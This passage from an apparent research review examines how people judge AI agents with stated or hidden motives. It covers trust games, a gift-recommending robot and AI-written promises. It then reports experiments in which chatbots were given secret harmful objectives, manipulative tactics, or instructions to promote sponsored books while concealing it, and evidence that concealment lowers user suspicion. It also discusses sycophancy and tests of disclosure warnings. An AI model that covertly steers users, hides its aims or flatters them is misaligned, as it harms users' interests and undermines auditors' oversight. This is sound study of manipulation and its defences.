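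| Average number of tokens sent | To a human | To an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| "Partner" who wants what is best for the sender | 6.31 | 6.32 |
| "Opponent" who wants what is best for itself | 4.85 | 3.47 |
| Cost of the selfish motive | 1.46 | 2.85 |

People trusted a well-meaning AI as much as a well-meaning human, but a selfish motive reduced transfers to the AI by almost twice as many tokens as transfers to the human. The difference between the two reductions, known as an interaction, was 1.39 tokens (p = 0.04). Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, is about 0.1 to 2.7 tokens, so the true difference could be negligible or very large. The evidence that a selfish motive reduces transfers to an AI at all is much stronger, with an interval for that reduction of about 1.9 to 3.8 tokens.

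A top skill rating raised the average transfer by only 0.67 tokens, with no clear difference between humans and AI agents, although Samson and Zaleskiewicz had predicted that competence would matter more than motive for an AI. But "skill" is ambiguous in this game, because a skilled opponent might be one who is good at keeping other people's money.

They suggest that a selfish AI evokes a wider fear of machines that pursue their own goals, but leave testing this to future studies. A less dramatic explanation is that people may expect even a selfish human to feel some obligation to return a favour, but expect an AI to do exactly what its description says. Senders would then give the AI less because they expect less back, even if they don't fear or dislike it more. Or they may think that tokens lost to a human at least benefit somebody, while tokens lost to an AI are wasted. Asking senders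 how many tokens they expected back would help separate these explanations.

The stakes were small. Each token was worth a penny, so the selfish motive cost the AI less than 3p per sender, and the study paid everyone 45p for taking part. Senders might be more careful with a week's wages at stake, but it is hard to say whether that would widen or narrow the difference between AI and human.

The descriptions also switched between "partner" and "opponent" when the motive changed. "Opponent" suggests a contest, and people may send less in a contest whatever they believe about the other player's motives. Since every description included a motive, the experiment cannot show how much the selfish motive lowered transfers and how much the kind one raised them. Participants also rated the player's friendliness and trustworthiness just before deciding how much to send, which may have encouraged them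 to act consistently with those ratings.

Selfishness also differs from manipulation. When a player is openly described as wanting what is best for themselves, the sender can take that motive into account, whereas a manipulative player would hide it by claiming to be a partner. The result therefore supports only the narrower claim that people give less to an AI when they know it is selfish.

Participants had seen no behaviour before they decided, so they had to rely almost entirely on the description. Chatbot users also have the conversation, which may confirm or contradict a stated motive.

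### A profit-making company behind a robot

In *The robotic mentalist* (Finkel and Krämer, 2022), participants did interact with the machine, and the motive belonged to the organisation behind it. At a German university, 200 people, mostly students, asked Pepper, a humanoid robot, to suggest a gift for someone they knew. An experimenter in the next room controlled the robot, which asked five questions about the recipient and then recommended vouchers for a dinner in the dark, a saltwater bath and a city trip, regardless of the answers.

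Half the participants were told that a profit-making voucher company supported the robot, and the other half that a student research project did. Both groups were told that the robot would consider vouchers from different sellers, but the company's robot recommended only the company's own. This is closer to manipulation than anything in the trust game, because the robot's behaviour conflicted with its stated intent.

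Participants saw somewhat more manipulative intent in the company than in the student project, rating them 4.82 and 4.32 out of 7. Because of an error, most of the first 111 participants never saw the questions about intent, so the comparison includes only 91 people.

The difference in perceived intent had no clear effect on how participants judged the robot or its advice. The figures below are averages across the three versions of the experiment, which differed in how well the robot was said to understand other minds.

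| Measure | Student project | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the robot (1–7) | 4.95 | 4.74 |
| Goodwill of the robot (1–7) | 4.56 | 4.42 |
| Intention to buy a recommended voucher (1–7) | 5.43 | 5.19 |
| Participants who chose to pay for the robot's help in a quiz | 65 | 66 |

The quiz came closest to offering participants a choice with consequences. They expected to earn points that would become a donation to an animal shelter, and they could give up 10 points in advance for the robot's hints. Almost exactly the same number in each group did. However, a company that wants to sell vouchers has no obvious reason to give wrong answers in a quiz about them. A participant could distrust the robot's recommendations and still value its knowledge, so the choice is better evidence of perceived ability than of perceived benevolence.

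All three ratings were slightly lower for the company's robot. Finkel and Krämer chose a sample size to detect a moderate effect, so they could have missed a small loss of credibility. The experimental manipulation was also weak, because the student project scored above the midpoint for manipulative intent and the company scored only half a point higher.

Participants may also have kept the company's motive separate from the robot. When asked who had decided which vouchers to present, 168 of the 200 named the robot, with almost no difference between the groups. This could explain why the result differs from that of the trust game, where the description attributed the selfish motive to the AI agent. If so, operators could keep a commercial aim out of users' minds by having the machine talk to them. Finkel and Krämer raise this concern, but add that people might pay more attention to the company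 in its own shop than in a university laboratory.

### Promises written by ChatGPT

A promise is a form of stated intent, and software can now write promises for people who have not decided to keep them. For *Trust in times of AI*, Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023) ran an online trust game in which 1,082 people played with other humans. The first player could opt out, which gave both players £1.25, or opt in and let the second player choose the outcome. The second player could either take £3.50 and leave the first with nothing, or accept £2.50 and roll a die, which gave the first player £3 unless it showed a one. A first player who received nothing could not tell whether the second had taken the £3.50 or rolled a one.

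The first player earns more on average by opting in if the second player is more than 50% likely to roll. The second player can therefore gain from promising to roll, and loses nothing by lying. In one condition, nobody could send messages. In another, the second player could write to the first before the first player decided whether to opt in. In the third, the second player could write their own message or choose one of five promises written by ChatGPT, and both players knew about this option.

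| | No messages | Own messages only | ChatGPT promises available |
|---|---|---|---|
| First players who opted in | 42% | 56% | 51% |
| Second players who rolled | 46% | 66% | 76% |
| First players who opted in after a promise | – | 62% | 57% |
| Second players who rolled after promising | – | 79% | 78% |

Promises increased trust even when people knew a machine might have written them. Bogliacino and colleagues conclude that people believed AI-written promises less, but the drop from 62% to 57% could be due to chance, with about 100 promises in one group and 148 in the other. Second players kept promises written by ChatGPT just as often as promises they had written themselves. They also made more promises when ChatGPT wrote them, since choosing one took almost no effort.

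First players reacted more strongly to silence. When ChatGPT's promises were available, 32 second players sent nothing, and only 28% of the first players paired with them opted in. First players may have suspected anyone who would not even click on a ready-made promise. If so, they were too suspicious, because about two-thirds of the silent players rolled. This is a small sample, but it suggests that people may treat the absence of a friendly statement as evidence of a bad motive when such a statement is easy to make.

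The experiment does not show whether people would believe an AI that made a promise on its own behalf, because the party who could cheat was always a human with human reasons for keeping their word.

### Do people expect machines to be less selfish?

In *Bad News?*, Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022) found that consumers are more likely to accept a worse-than-expected offer, and are more satisfied, when it comes from an AI rather than a human. When the offer is better than expected, they respond better to a human. In one example, a passenger's ride home costs three times as much as the ride out. The passenger would resent a person who set that price, but doesn't think of an algorithm as greedy. For the same reason, the passenger gives an algorithm less credit for a bargain. People ascribed stronger intentions to AI agents that looked more human, which reduced the difference between their responses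 to AI and human offers.

In *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents When They Make Unreasonably Generous Offers*, Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025) asked 855 Americans to imagine buying a used car from a salesman or a sales robot. Participants rated the salesman's self-interest at 5.28 out of 7 and the robot's at 2.77. When the seller offered a $30,000 car for $5,000, suspicion of a hidden agenda rose by 1.34 points for the salesman and 0.56 for the robot, and the odds of buying were 2.25 times higher with the robot. The large discount also raised suspicion of the dealership's manager, so some participants looked beyond the seller for a motive.

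This seems to contradict Garvey and colleagues' finding that generous offers do better when they come from a human. The same assumption, that machines are less likely than people to have motives, can explain both results. People see a modest discount as kind when a person offers it, but not when an algorithm does. When the discount is about 85%, they suspect a person of trying to trick them, and a robot seems less likely to do that.

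Games with real offers give less support to the idea that people forgive machines. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* reports that over 21 rounds, people were more likely to reject a disadvantageous offer from an AI than from a human.

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people bargain in a laboratory over points worth real money, either with each other or with GPT-5.4, a large language model from OpenAI. People were about as likely to accept an opening offer below an even split from the AI (86.0%) as from a human (85.3%). But the AI almost always offered 40 points out of 100, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people react to a much greedier AI.

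In a further condition, Fu and colleagues sometimes counted the AI's earnings towards another participant's pay, and acceptance of unequal offers rose to 97.6%. They interpret this as concern for the person who might benefit, which would fit the idea that senders in the trust game saw tokens lost to an AI as wasted. But participants learned only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, so some may have accepted because they hoped to receive the AI's share themselves. The change also did not lead people to offer the AI more.

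The consumer findings can be reconciled with the 2026 trust game. Garvey and colleagues studied what people infer about an AI's intentions from an offer, while Samson and Zaleskiewicz told people what the AI wanted. The assumption that machines have no selfish motives can protect an AI only until people are told that it has one. Lebrun and colleagues also found that perceived self-interest rose by 0.88 points when the robot was described as able to think for itself and set its own prices. An "AI agent" described as wanting what is best for itself is even less like the neutral algorithm that sets a fare.

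This explains why trust in the AI fell more steeply, but not why it ended up lower than trust in the selfish human. If the statement only removed a favourable assumption, people should have sent both selfish players about the same amount. Something else must have led them to send the AI less. Perhaps they believed that a selfish human would still feel some obligation to give money back.

The decisions also differ in what the motive can affect. A passenger who sees a tripled fare knows what the ride will cost, so the motive behind the price changes only how much they resent it. A sender has to hand over tokens before the receiver's motive determines how many come back. A bad motive should therefore matter more when people depend on what the agent does next, or on claims they cannot check. A user of the subscription-selling chatbot can judge the monthly price without trusting the chatbot, but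 has no such way to judge its claim that they will relapse without more sessions.

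## Do people notice manipulation when nobody warns them?

Researchers can also reverse the priming experiment by giving an agent a manipulative objective and not telling users. Any suspicion must then come from the agent's behaviour or from what users already expected. In the experiments that measured suspicion, most people voiced none, even when the agent had clearly changed their choices.

### A hidden objective in everyday decisions

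Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral agent had instructions to act in the user's interest. The manipulative agent had a secret points system that gave it 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. The third agent had the same points system plus a list of eleven psychological tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt.

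About half the participants imagined choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The others imagined coping with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a product that probably did not exist, or a cheap one whose subscription fees eventually exceeded the budget. The harmful ways of coping were withdrawal, venting and self-blame.

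Participants rated each option out of 10, talked to the agent for at least ten turns and rated the options again. Sabour and colleagues counted a harmful shift when a participant's favourite changed to a harmful option, even if the previous favourite was harmful too.

| | Neutral agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | | | |
| Shifts to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
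| Shifts to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Users who found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Users who mentioned signs of influence | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Personal problems** | | | |
| Shifts to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Shifts to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Users who found the agent helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Users who mentioned signs of influence | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

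In total, 23 of the 154 people with a manipulative agent (15%) mentioned signs of influence, compared with one of the 79 people with the neutral agent. The true share who felt suspicious may be higher, because nobody asked participants about ulterior motives. The count includes only those who raised the subject when describing their overall impression.

Participants also rated how personalised, sound and informative the agent was, and these ratings did not differ clearly between the three agents. But these qualities all concern how good the advice is, which is closer to perceived ability than to perceived benevolence.

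Suspicion may not have protected the people who felt it. The 38 people who discussed purchases with the tactical agent shifted to a harmful option in about 68 of their 114 decisions. If the eleven who mentioned influence had resisted every time, the other 27 would have had to shift in 84% of their decisions. That is possible, but more likely some of the suspicious participants also shifted, perhaps because they became suspicious too late.

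Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, because adding a list of tactics made almost no difference. But even the agent without the list was told to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses, and to choose a strategy before each reply. The result therefore shows that GPT-4o did not need a list of tactics to cause harm, but it does not show what GPT-4o would have done with only a hidden objective.

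The decisions were also imaginary, so participants lost nothing by following bad advice and had little reason to examine it. This could have made them easier to sway and slower to suspect manipulation. On the other hand, the study excluded people with mental or physical illnesses, who might be more vulnerable.

### Hidden incentives and changes of belief

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They had 1,035 people in the US and the UK choose an everyday question and discuss it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. People who chose the question of whether mental-health apps actually help rated, before and after the conversation, how far they agreed on a scale from 0 to 100 that paid mental-health tools generally work better than free practices. An operator who wanted its chatbot to sell subscriptions would have reason to encourage that belief.

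The agent was neutral in two of the six conditions. In the other four, it had a hidden incentive and a changing set of manipulative tactics to draw on. The incentive was harmful to the user in two of these four conditions and prosocial in the other two, for instance to encourage healthy ways of coping. Within each pair of conditions, one agent tailored its replies to the participant's personal profile and the other gave generic replies.

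Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points across all six conditions. When Shen and colleagues repeated the study with 115 people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average was 15.8.

These averages count changes in either direction, so a rise from 40 to 55 and a fall from 55 to 40 are both 15 points. They also include changes of mind after a balanced conversation and differences due to careless use of the slider the second time. They therefore cannot be used to measure how much the hidden incentives changed people's beliefs.

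Shen and colleagues also report a standardised effect of 0.148, or 0.167 for Gemini. This compares participants' ratings before and after the conversation, not manipulative agents with neutral ones. If they calculated it in the usual way, dividing the average change by the standard deviation of the changes (about 22 points), the average rating changed by only about 3 points. Individual beliefs moved a good deal, but in both directions.

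Manipulation can be strong even if beliefs show little net movement when harmful and prosocial incentives are averaged together, because the two would tend to push the same belief in opposite directions and partly cancel out. A harmful incentive doubled the odds that a participant would shift towards the harmful belief, which is more informative. If 40% of the other participants shifted that way, for example, doubling the odds would raise the share to 57%. The clearest test would compare the size and direction of the average change in each manipulative condition to the change with a neutral agent.

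Informed readers could detect the agents' objectives in the conversations. Two trained annotators rated how strongly each agent pursued a hidden incentive in a sample of conversations. Their ratings averaged 4.54 out of 5 for the manipulative conditions and 1.42 for the neutral ones. They gave the same incentive rating in 13 of 17 conversations, but agreed on how manipulative the agent was in only 6. It seems easier to recognise that an agent is pushing for something than to decide whether it is pushing unfairly. The annotators were also looking for an incentive, whereas participants had come for advice.

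### Sponsored products in chatbot answers

Advertising gives operators an ordinary reason to set a hidden objective. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book they expected to receive. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, but did not tell four of the five groups, about 1,600 people, that any books were sponsored.

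One of these groups used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. The others talked to one of five leading language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For one group, the chatbot only showed sponsored books first. For another, it also had instructions to persuade people to choose them, and for the last, it had instructions to persuade people and hide that it was doing so.

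| | Search page | Chat, sponsored books first | Chat, told to persuade | Chat, told to persuade and conceal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a sponsored book | 22.4% | 26.8% | 61.2% | 40.7% |
| Reported noticing bias | about 12% | about 10% | 22.3% | 14.6% |
| Accuracy in naming the promoted books, among those who noticed bias | 24.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 68.0% |
| Change in the share who kept the book, after being told | −1.2 points | −3.2 points | about −5 points | about −5 points |

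Salvi and colleagues report what share of each of the two persuasion groups noticed bias. The shares for the other two groups are calculated by dividing each group's overall detection score by the accuracy of those who noticed.

These two approximate figures show how often people report bias when a chatbot or search page makes no effort to persuade. About one person in ten did so, and most of those then named the wrong books. Compared with this background, 22.3% is a modest increase and 14.6% is barely an increase. Yet the chatbot with instructions to conceal raised the choice of sponsored books by 14 percentage points over the chatbot that only placed them first. The participants may also have been unusually alert, since all of them had agreed to take part in studies involving deception.

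How the models persuaded people helps explain why so few noticed. When the chatbot had open instructions to persuade, it described sponsored books in 67 more words, on average, than other books. The models also added caveats and warnings to the other books, or described them briefly and flatly. In an analysis of the conversations, playing down the other books in these ways predicted the choice of a sponsored book more strongly than praise did. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. Still, a warning that a rival novel has a slow start sounds like candour, and it is hard for a reader to notice that a chatbot showed no enthusiasm for a book.

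If chatbots steer users largely by neglecting the alternatives, users might protect themselves by asking for equal treatment of every option. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested short requests that a user could add to a question, and the most effective one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models. To fill in a table, a chatbot has to describe every option under the same headings. A user who asked for one out of habit would benefit without suspecting manipulation.

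Before participants learned of the sponsorship, those who used any version of the chatbot were more satisfied than those who used the search page. Salvi and colleagues did not ask them to rate the chatbot again afterwards, but they did offer participants a dollar in place of the book, both before and after revealing which books were sponsored. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book at first. That share fell by about 5 points after the reveal, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book switched to the dollar.

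Salvi and colleagues interpret this fall as reactance, but it may equally have been a sensible correction. Participants had learned that the chatbot praised the book for a reason unrelated to their taste, so the book was less likely to suit them. Most of them still kept it. The sponsored books came at random from the same well-reviewed catalogue, so many participants may have liked what they chose and so had no bad outcome to make them suspicious.

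Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, come closer to measuring what people thought of the answers themselves. They built a chatbot that inferred users' interests and worked matching products into its replies, and tested it with 179 people. Participants rated replies containing unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than replies without ads, although the advertising slightly reduced the chatbot's performance on some standard tests. Once participants learned about the advertising, they called it manipulative, deceptive and intrusive.

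These reactions don't show how much participants would have lowered their ratings of the replies they had read. People may condemn a practice in general and still think the restaurant it led them to was a good suggestion.

Many of Tang and colleagues' participants noticed the products but did not think of them as advertisements. A user of the subscription-selling chatbot could likewise remember every mention of the paid plan and consider each one a well-meant suggestion. Asking users whether they saw anything unusual would therefore not show whether they had inferred why somebody put the product's name there.

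### Agreement and compliments

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with users and flatter them, even when this makes their answers less truthful. Unlike hidden advertising, it can arise without anyone intending it. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that was too flattering, and acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term user satisfaction. The assigned objective of pleasing users was not sinister in itself, but the resulting behaviour could still mislead them.

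In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) asked 224 Americans to discuss self-driving cars with an agent based on GPT-4o. For half the participants, the agent adapted to them by asking for their opinion and then giving only arguments on that side. For the other half, it kept presenting both sides. In each half, the agent complimented some participants and kept a neutral tone with the rest.

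Participants hardly noticed the difference. Those with an adapting agent gave an average answer of 4.58 out of 7 when asked whether its opinions seemed to change to match theirs, compared with 4.01 for those with a balanced agent. Ratings of how complimentary the agent was differed even less (4.97 and 4.81), although one version was instructed to praise people and the other not to.

Sun and Wang also measured how authentic the agent seemed, with higher scores meaning more authentic. Among other things, they asked whether it was pretending to please its users, which is close to asking about manipulative intent.

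| | Adapted to the user's opinion | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary tone | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Adapting seemed less authentic when the agent also paid compliments, and more authentic when it did not. The evidence for this reversal is fairly weak (p = 0.033), and neither gap is clearly different from zero on its own. But the pattern makes sense, because someone who agrees with everything you say and praises you for it appears to want something, while someone who reaches your conclusion without praising you appears to have thought about it. If the pattern holds, an obvious flatterer is less worrying than an agent that adapts without compliments, because users have a chance of recognising the flattery.

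The effects on trust and continued use are harder to establish. Participants felt less reactance towards the adapting agent (2.09, compared with 2.75 for the balanced one), and those who felt less reactance trusted the agent's competence more and were more likely to intend to keep using it. Compliments increased the sense of human contact, which was also associated with more trust and more intention to continue. Sun and Wang interpret both patterns as indirect effects of the agent's behaviour. However, random assignment supports only the claim that the behaviour changed these feelings, not that the feelings changed trust or intended use. A participant who liked the agent for some other reason would probably have reported less reactance, more trust and more interest in using it again.

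Such behaviour can read as caring because users have to judge benevolence from signs that are easy to see, such as agreement, warmth and attention to what they say. The harm from bad advice usually comes later, and users never see the better reply they might have received. Suppose a user tells the mental-health chatbot that their colleagues look down on them. The chatbot could agree and suggest eating lunch alone, or it could ask what the colleagues actually said. Agreement feels loyal and a quiet lunch is a relief that day, while the question may feel like doubt, even though it is more likely to help. Similarly, Sun and Wang's balanced agent provoked more reactance than the one that told people only what they already believed.

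The results for personal problems in Sabour and colleagues' experiment fit this account. The agent with a list of tactics most often appealed to pleasant feelings (46% of its replies) and rarely tried to induce guilt (5%). Fewer than one in ten users who discussed personal problems with this agent mentioned any sign of influence, compared with nearly three in ten of those who discussed purchases with it. People may expect a sales pitch when they shop but nothing similar when they ask for comfort.

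### What a lack of suspicion is worth

We can use these experiments to estimate how much a user's lack of suspicion should reassure an auditor. In Sabour and colleagues' study, 85% of people with a manipulative agent mentioned no sign of influence, compared with 99% of people with the neutral one. If an auditor initially thinks an agent is equally likely to be manipulative or neutral, hearing from one user who voices no suspicion should lower the probability of manipulation from 50% to 46%. Using the bookshop figures, the probability also falls to 46% when the alternative is a chatbot that only places sponsored books first, but only to about 49% when it is the chatbot with instructions to conceal.

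A user who does voice suspicion is much stronger evidence. Using Sabour and colleagues' figures, one such user should raise the auditor's estimate from 50% to about 92%, although this result depends on the one person in the neutral group who was suspicious. In the bookshop, where more people reported bias without any persuasion, the estimate would rise to about 70%.

An auditor could learn more from the silence of thousands of users than from the silence of one, but only if they knew how often users of an honest agent complain about the same kind of advice. That rate evidently varies between shopping and personal problems, and it probably depends on whether anyone asks. Comparing two versions of an agent by their complaints can also favour the one that hides its persuasion. Of the two persuasive chatbots in the bookshop experiment, the one instructed to hide what it was doing aroused less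 suspicion, so an operator who chose on that basis would have kept it.

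## What happens when a real persuasive aim is disclosed?

If users rarely notice a hidden aim unaided, an obvious remedy is to tell them. The warning in the 2023 priming experiment described a motive that the chatbot did not have. In most of the experiments below, the agent had real instructions to change people's minds or choices, and the researchers told some users so. Disclosing the aim greatly reduced the agent's influence in political conversations and everyday advice, but had much less effect in a shop. Telling people only that they were talking to an AI had no measurable effect.

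### One chatbot and three notices

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The chatbot's instructions were to use facts and evidence to win the user over to the policy, and not to reveal this goal. Every participant learned that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

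About a third of the users saw no other notice. Another third saw an identity disclosure, which consisted of a card and a permanent banner stating that their conversation partner was an AI. The rest saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. This addition named the position the chatbot would argue for, warned that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal, and quoted some of its instructions word for word. The chatbot was identical for everyone and had no information about which notice a user had seen.

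The first row below gives the average change in support for the policy. The other rows are estimates for someone who was neutral beforehand.

| | No notice | Identity disclosure | Identity and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the policy (0–100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| "My conversation partner tried to manipulate me" (1–7) | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot (0–100) | 63.1 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
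| Anger (1–7) | 1.72 | 1.74 | 1.87 |
| Counterarguing during the conversation (1–7) | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods (1–7) | 4.85 | 4.80 | 4.46 |
| Support for penalties against the campaign (1–7) | 3.49 | 3.45 | 3.81 |

A difference that could be due to chance does not prove that two groups are alike, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test. This checks whether the data rule out every effect larger than a margin fixed in advance. Their margin of 3.7 points was generous because it was more than a quarter of the chatbot's total effect. The 90% confidence interval for the effect of identity disclosure was within that margin, from −2.0 to +2.1 points, so the label removed at most about a sixth of the persuasion.

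Adding the intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the identity disclosure alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). It also raised perceived manipulation by 0.62 points and lowered warmth by 5.0. Yet people who had read that the chatbot would try to change their opinion and hide its goal tended to disagree that it had tried to manipulate them. Perhaps they considered its use of facts a fair way to argue. Or, as Carroll and colleagues' covertness criterion would suggest, they may have seen the attempt as persuasion rather than manipulation because the card had revealed the aim.

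The disclosure had no detectable effect on anger, which stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group. But 15.5% of participants who saw the intent disclosure openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, about twice the share in either of the other groups. This looks more like the coping that Friestad and Wright described than like reactance, which should involve anger. Attitudes still moved 6.3 points in the campaign's favour, so there was no boomerang effect on average.

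People who saw the intent disclosure also wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no notice (3.4 against 3.0), although they reported enjoying the conversation less. An operator who measured engagement by message count would have concluded that the disclosure helped the business. But the participants were paid and had to complete two rounds. Outside the study, some of those who stayed to argue might never have opened the chat.

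Participants also judged the campaign's methods 0.34 points less acceptable after the intent disclosure, and their support for penalties rose by 0.35. The identity disclosure had neither effect.

Participants reported their own attitudes a few minutes after reading that the chatbot was meant to change those attitudes, so some may have understated how far they had moved to avoid seeming easily led. The increase in open disagreement suggests that the disclosure also had a real effect, but this experiment cannot show how much of the 6.8 points came from people being less willing to admit they had been persuaded.

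### Why the AI label made no difference

At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one shown no label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the group shown no label wrongly remembered seeing one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that most people learned nothing new from the identity disclosure.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because labels have also failed when they did tell people something new. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy. Some readers were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Among those who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message and 31% thought an AI had. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points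 on average, and the AI label changed that effect by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0). The team collected its data in 2024, and the word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI.

A more recent experiment did find an effect. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines debated a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Those who knew it was an AI became 7 points less confident in the theory, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who thought they were talking to a person, such as a trainee journalist, became about 13 points less confident and saw their partner as more neutral.

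Part of that difference may arise because Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, nearly a third of the human-label group. If these sceptics had reacted as people with the AI label did, including them would have lowered the human-label average from about 13 points to 11, which still leaves a sizeable difference. Boissin and colleagues had found no such effect with a similar method and a wider range of conspiracy theories. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the results differ because health matters more to people personally, or because public opinion of chatbots has worsened.

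Identity disclosure is still useful where an AI might otherwise pass as a human, and it also affects how people judge images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images in social media posts reduced belief in the posts' central claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, which are small effects. The contrast with policy arguments makes sense, because a photograph supports a claim only if a camera took it, while a statistic about housing is no less true when software quotes it. But a reader who knows that the software was instructed to argue for one side has reason to wonder which statistics it left out.

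### How much does a warning need to reveal?

The intent disclosure in the policy experiment revealed the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to hide the goal, any of which might have been enough on its own. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a much simpler, general warning. They warned participants that language models can have motives besides accuracy, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side. They did not say that the model in the conversation would do any of this.

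Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced attitude change by 48%. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which position the model would argue for. This specific warning reduced attitude change by 3.5 points and the general warning by 3.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published test result is also compatible with an extra benefit of about 3 points from the specific warning, so more detail may still help.

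The 48% figure is uncertain, partly because it depends on how the results are averaged. It is the average of percentage reductions across topics and styles of argument. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead, the warnings removed about 2 points, and the average shift without a warning was 8.4, which makes the reduction closer to a quarter than a half. The two calculations give different weight to each topic, and the average of 8.4 is itself very uncertain.

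If a general warning works nearly as well as a specific one, people may only need a reason to read critically, and may be able to work out the direction of the argument themselves. This is plausible in politics, where repeated praise for one policy soon makes a chatbot's slant obvious. It is less plausible for the subscription-selling chatbot described earlier, because a user who is told only that AI can be biased may not connect a remark about relapse with the operator's sales target.

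### Warnings about sponsored products

Results were less encouraging in the fifth group of the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues. These participants knew beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and each promoted book carried a "Sponsored" label. They still chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, compared with 61.2% when a similar chatbot gave no warning. The difference is not statistically significant, although the data are compatible with a reduction of up to about 12 percentage points. At face value, these figures mean that the chatbot with the warning kept more than four-fifths of its advantage over one that merely listed sponsored books first.

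Shoppers may have been unconcerned by the disclosure because they are used to sponsored products, and a good book is no worse for being advertised. Labelling the sponsored book also doesn't correct the chatbot's dull descriptions of the other books. Participants in the political experiments already had an opinion, so they could discount what the chatbot said and return to their original view, whereas someone who has never heard of any of the books has no earlier preference to return to.

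Even in the warned group, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar was 5 percentage points lower because of the explanation at the end of the experiment. The drop was about as large among people who had received no warning. Evidently, some of the warned people learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the warning and labels.

### Flags during a conversation

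Users who see a notice at the start have to remember it while the agent talks. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, instead tested an interface that points out manipulation as it happens. They gave 488 Americans an adviser adapted from one of the agents in Shen and colleagues' study of hidden incentives. The adviser had a harmful objective, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions, and could choose from 17 manipulative tactics.

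After the agent's third reply, a notice interrupted the chat to warn 238 participants that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags under the replies labelled the pressure in use as emotional, cognitive or social. A user who opened a tagged reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve. The other 250 participants talked to the same agent without the notice, tags or explanations.

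Participants' beliefs shifted towards the agent's objective by an average of 15.3 points without the flags and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. After adjusting for differences between topics, the gap was 12.1 points (95% interval 7.9 to 16.3). The gap is a better guide than the percentage because some of the shift in both groups may not have been persuasion. The system offered participants topics on which they had given low ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again, even if nothing has persuaded them. If this drift accounted for 3 points in each group, the flags would have removed almost all of the persuasion.

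The flags also changed what people thought of the agent. The last column gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

| Rating from 1 to 7 | Without flags | With flags | Difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | −0.84 |
| The agent was ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | −0.85 |
| The agent was capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | −0.52 |
| The advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 | +0.67 |
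| I plan to act on at least some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 | −0.52 |

These results broadly fit the prediction, based on Mayer and colleagues' model, that suspicion harms perceived benevolence more than perceived ability. But the ability rating also fell by a full point, perhaps because participants had seen the agent's reasoning picked apart on screen, or because people who dislike an agent rate it lower on everything.

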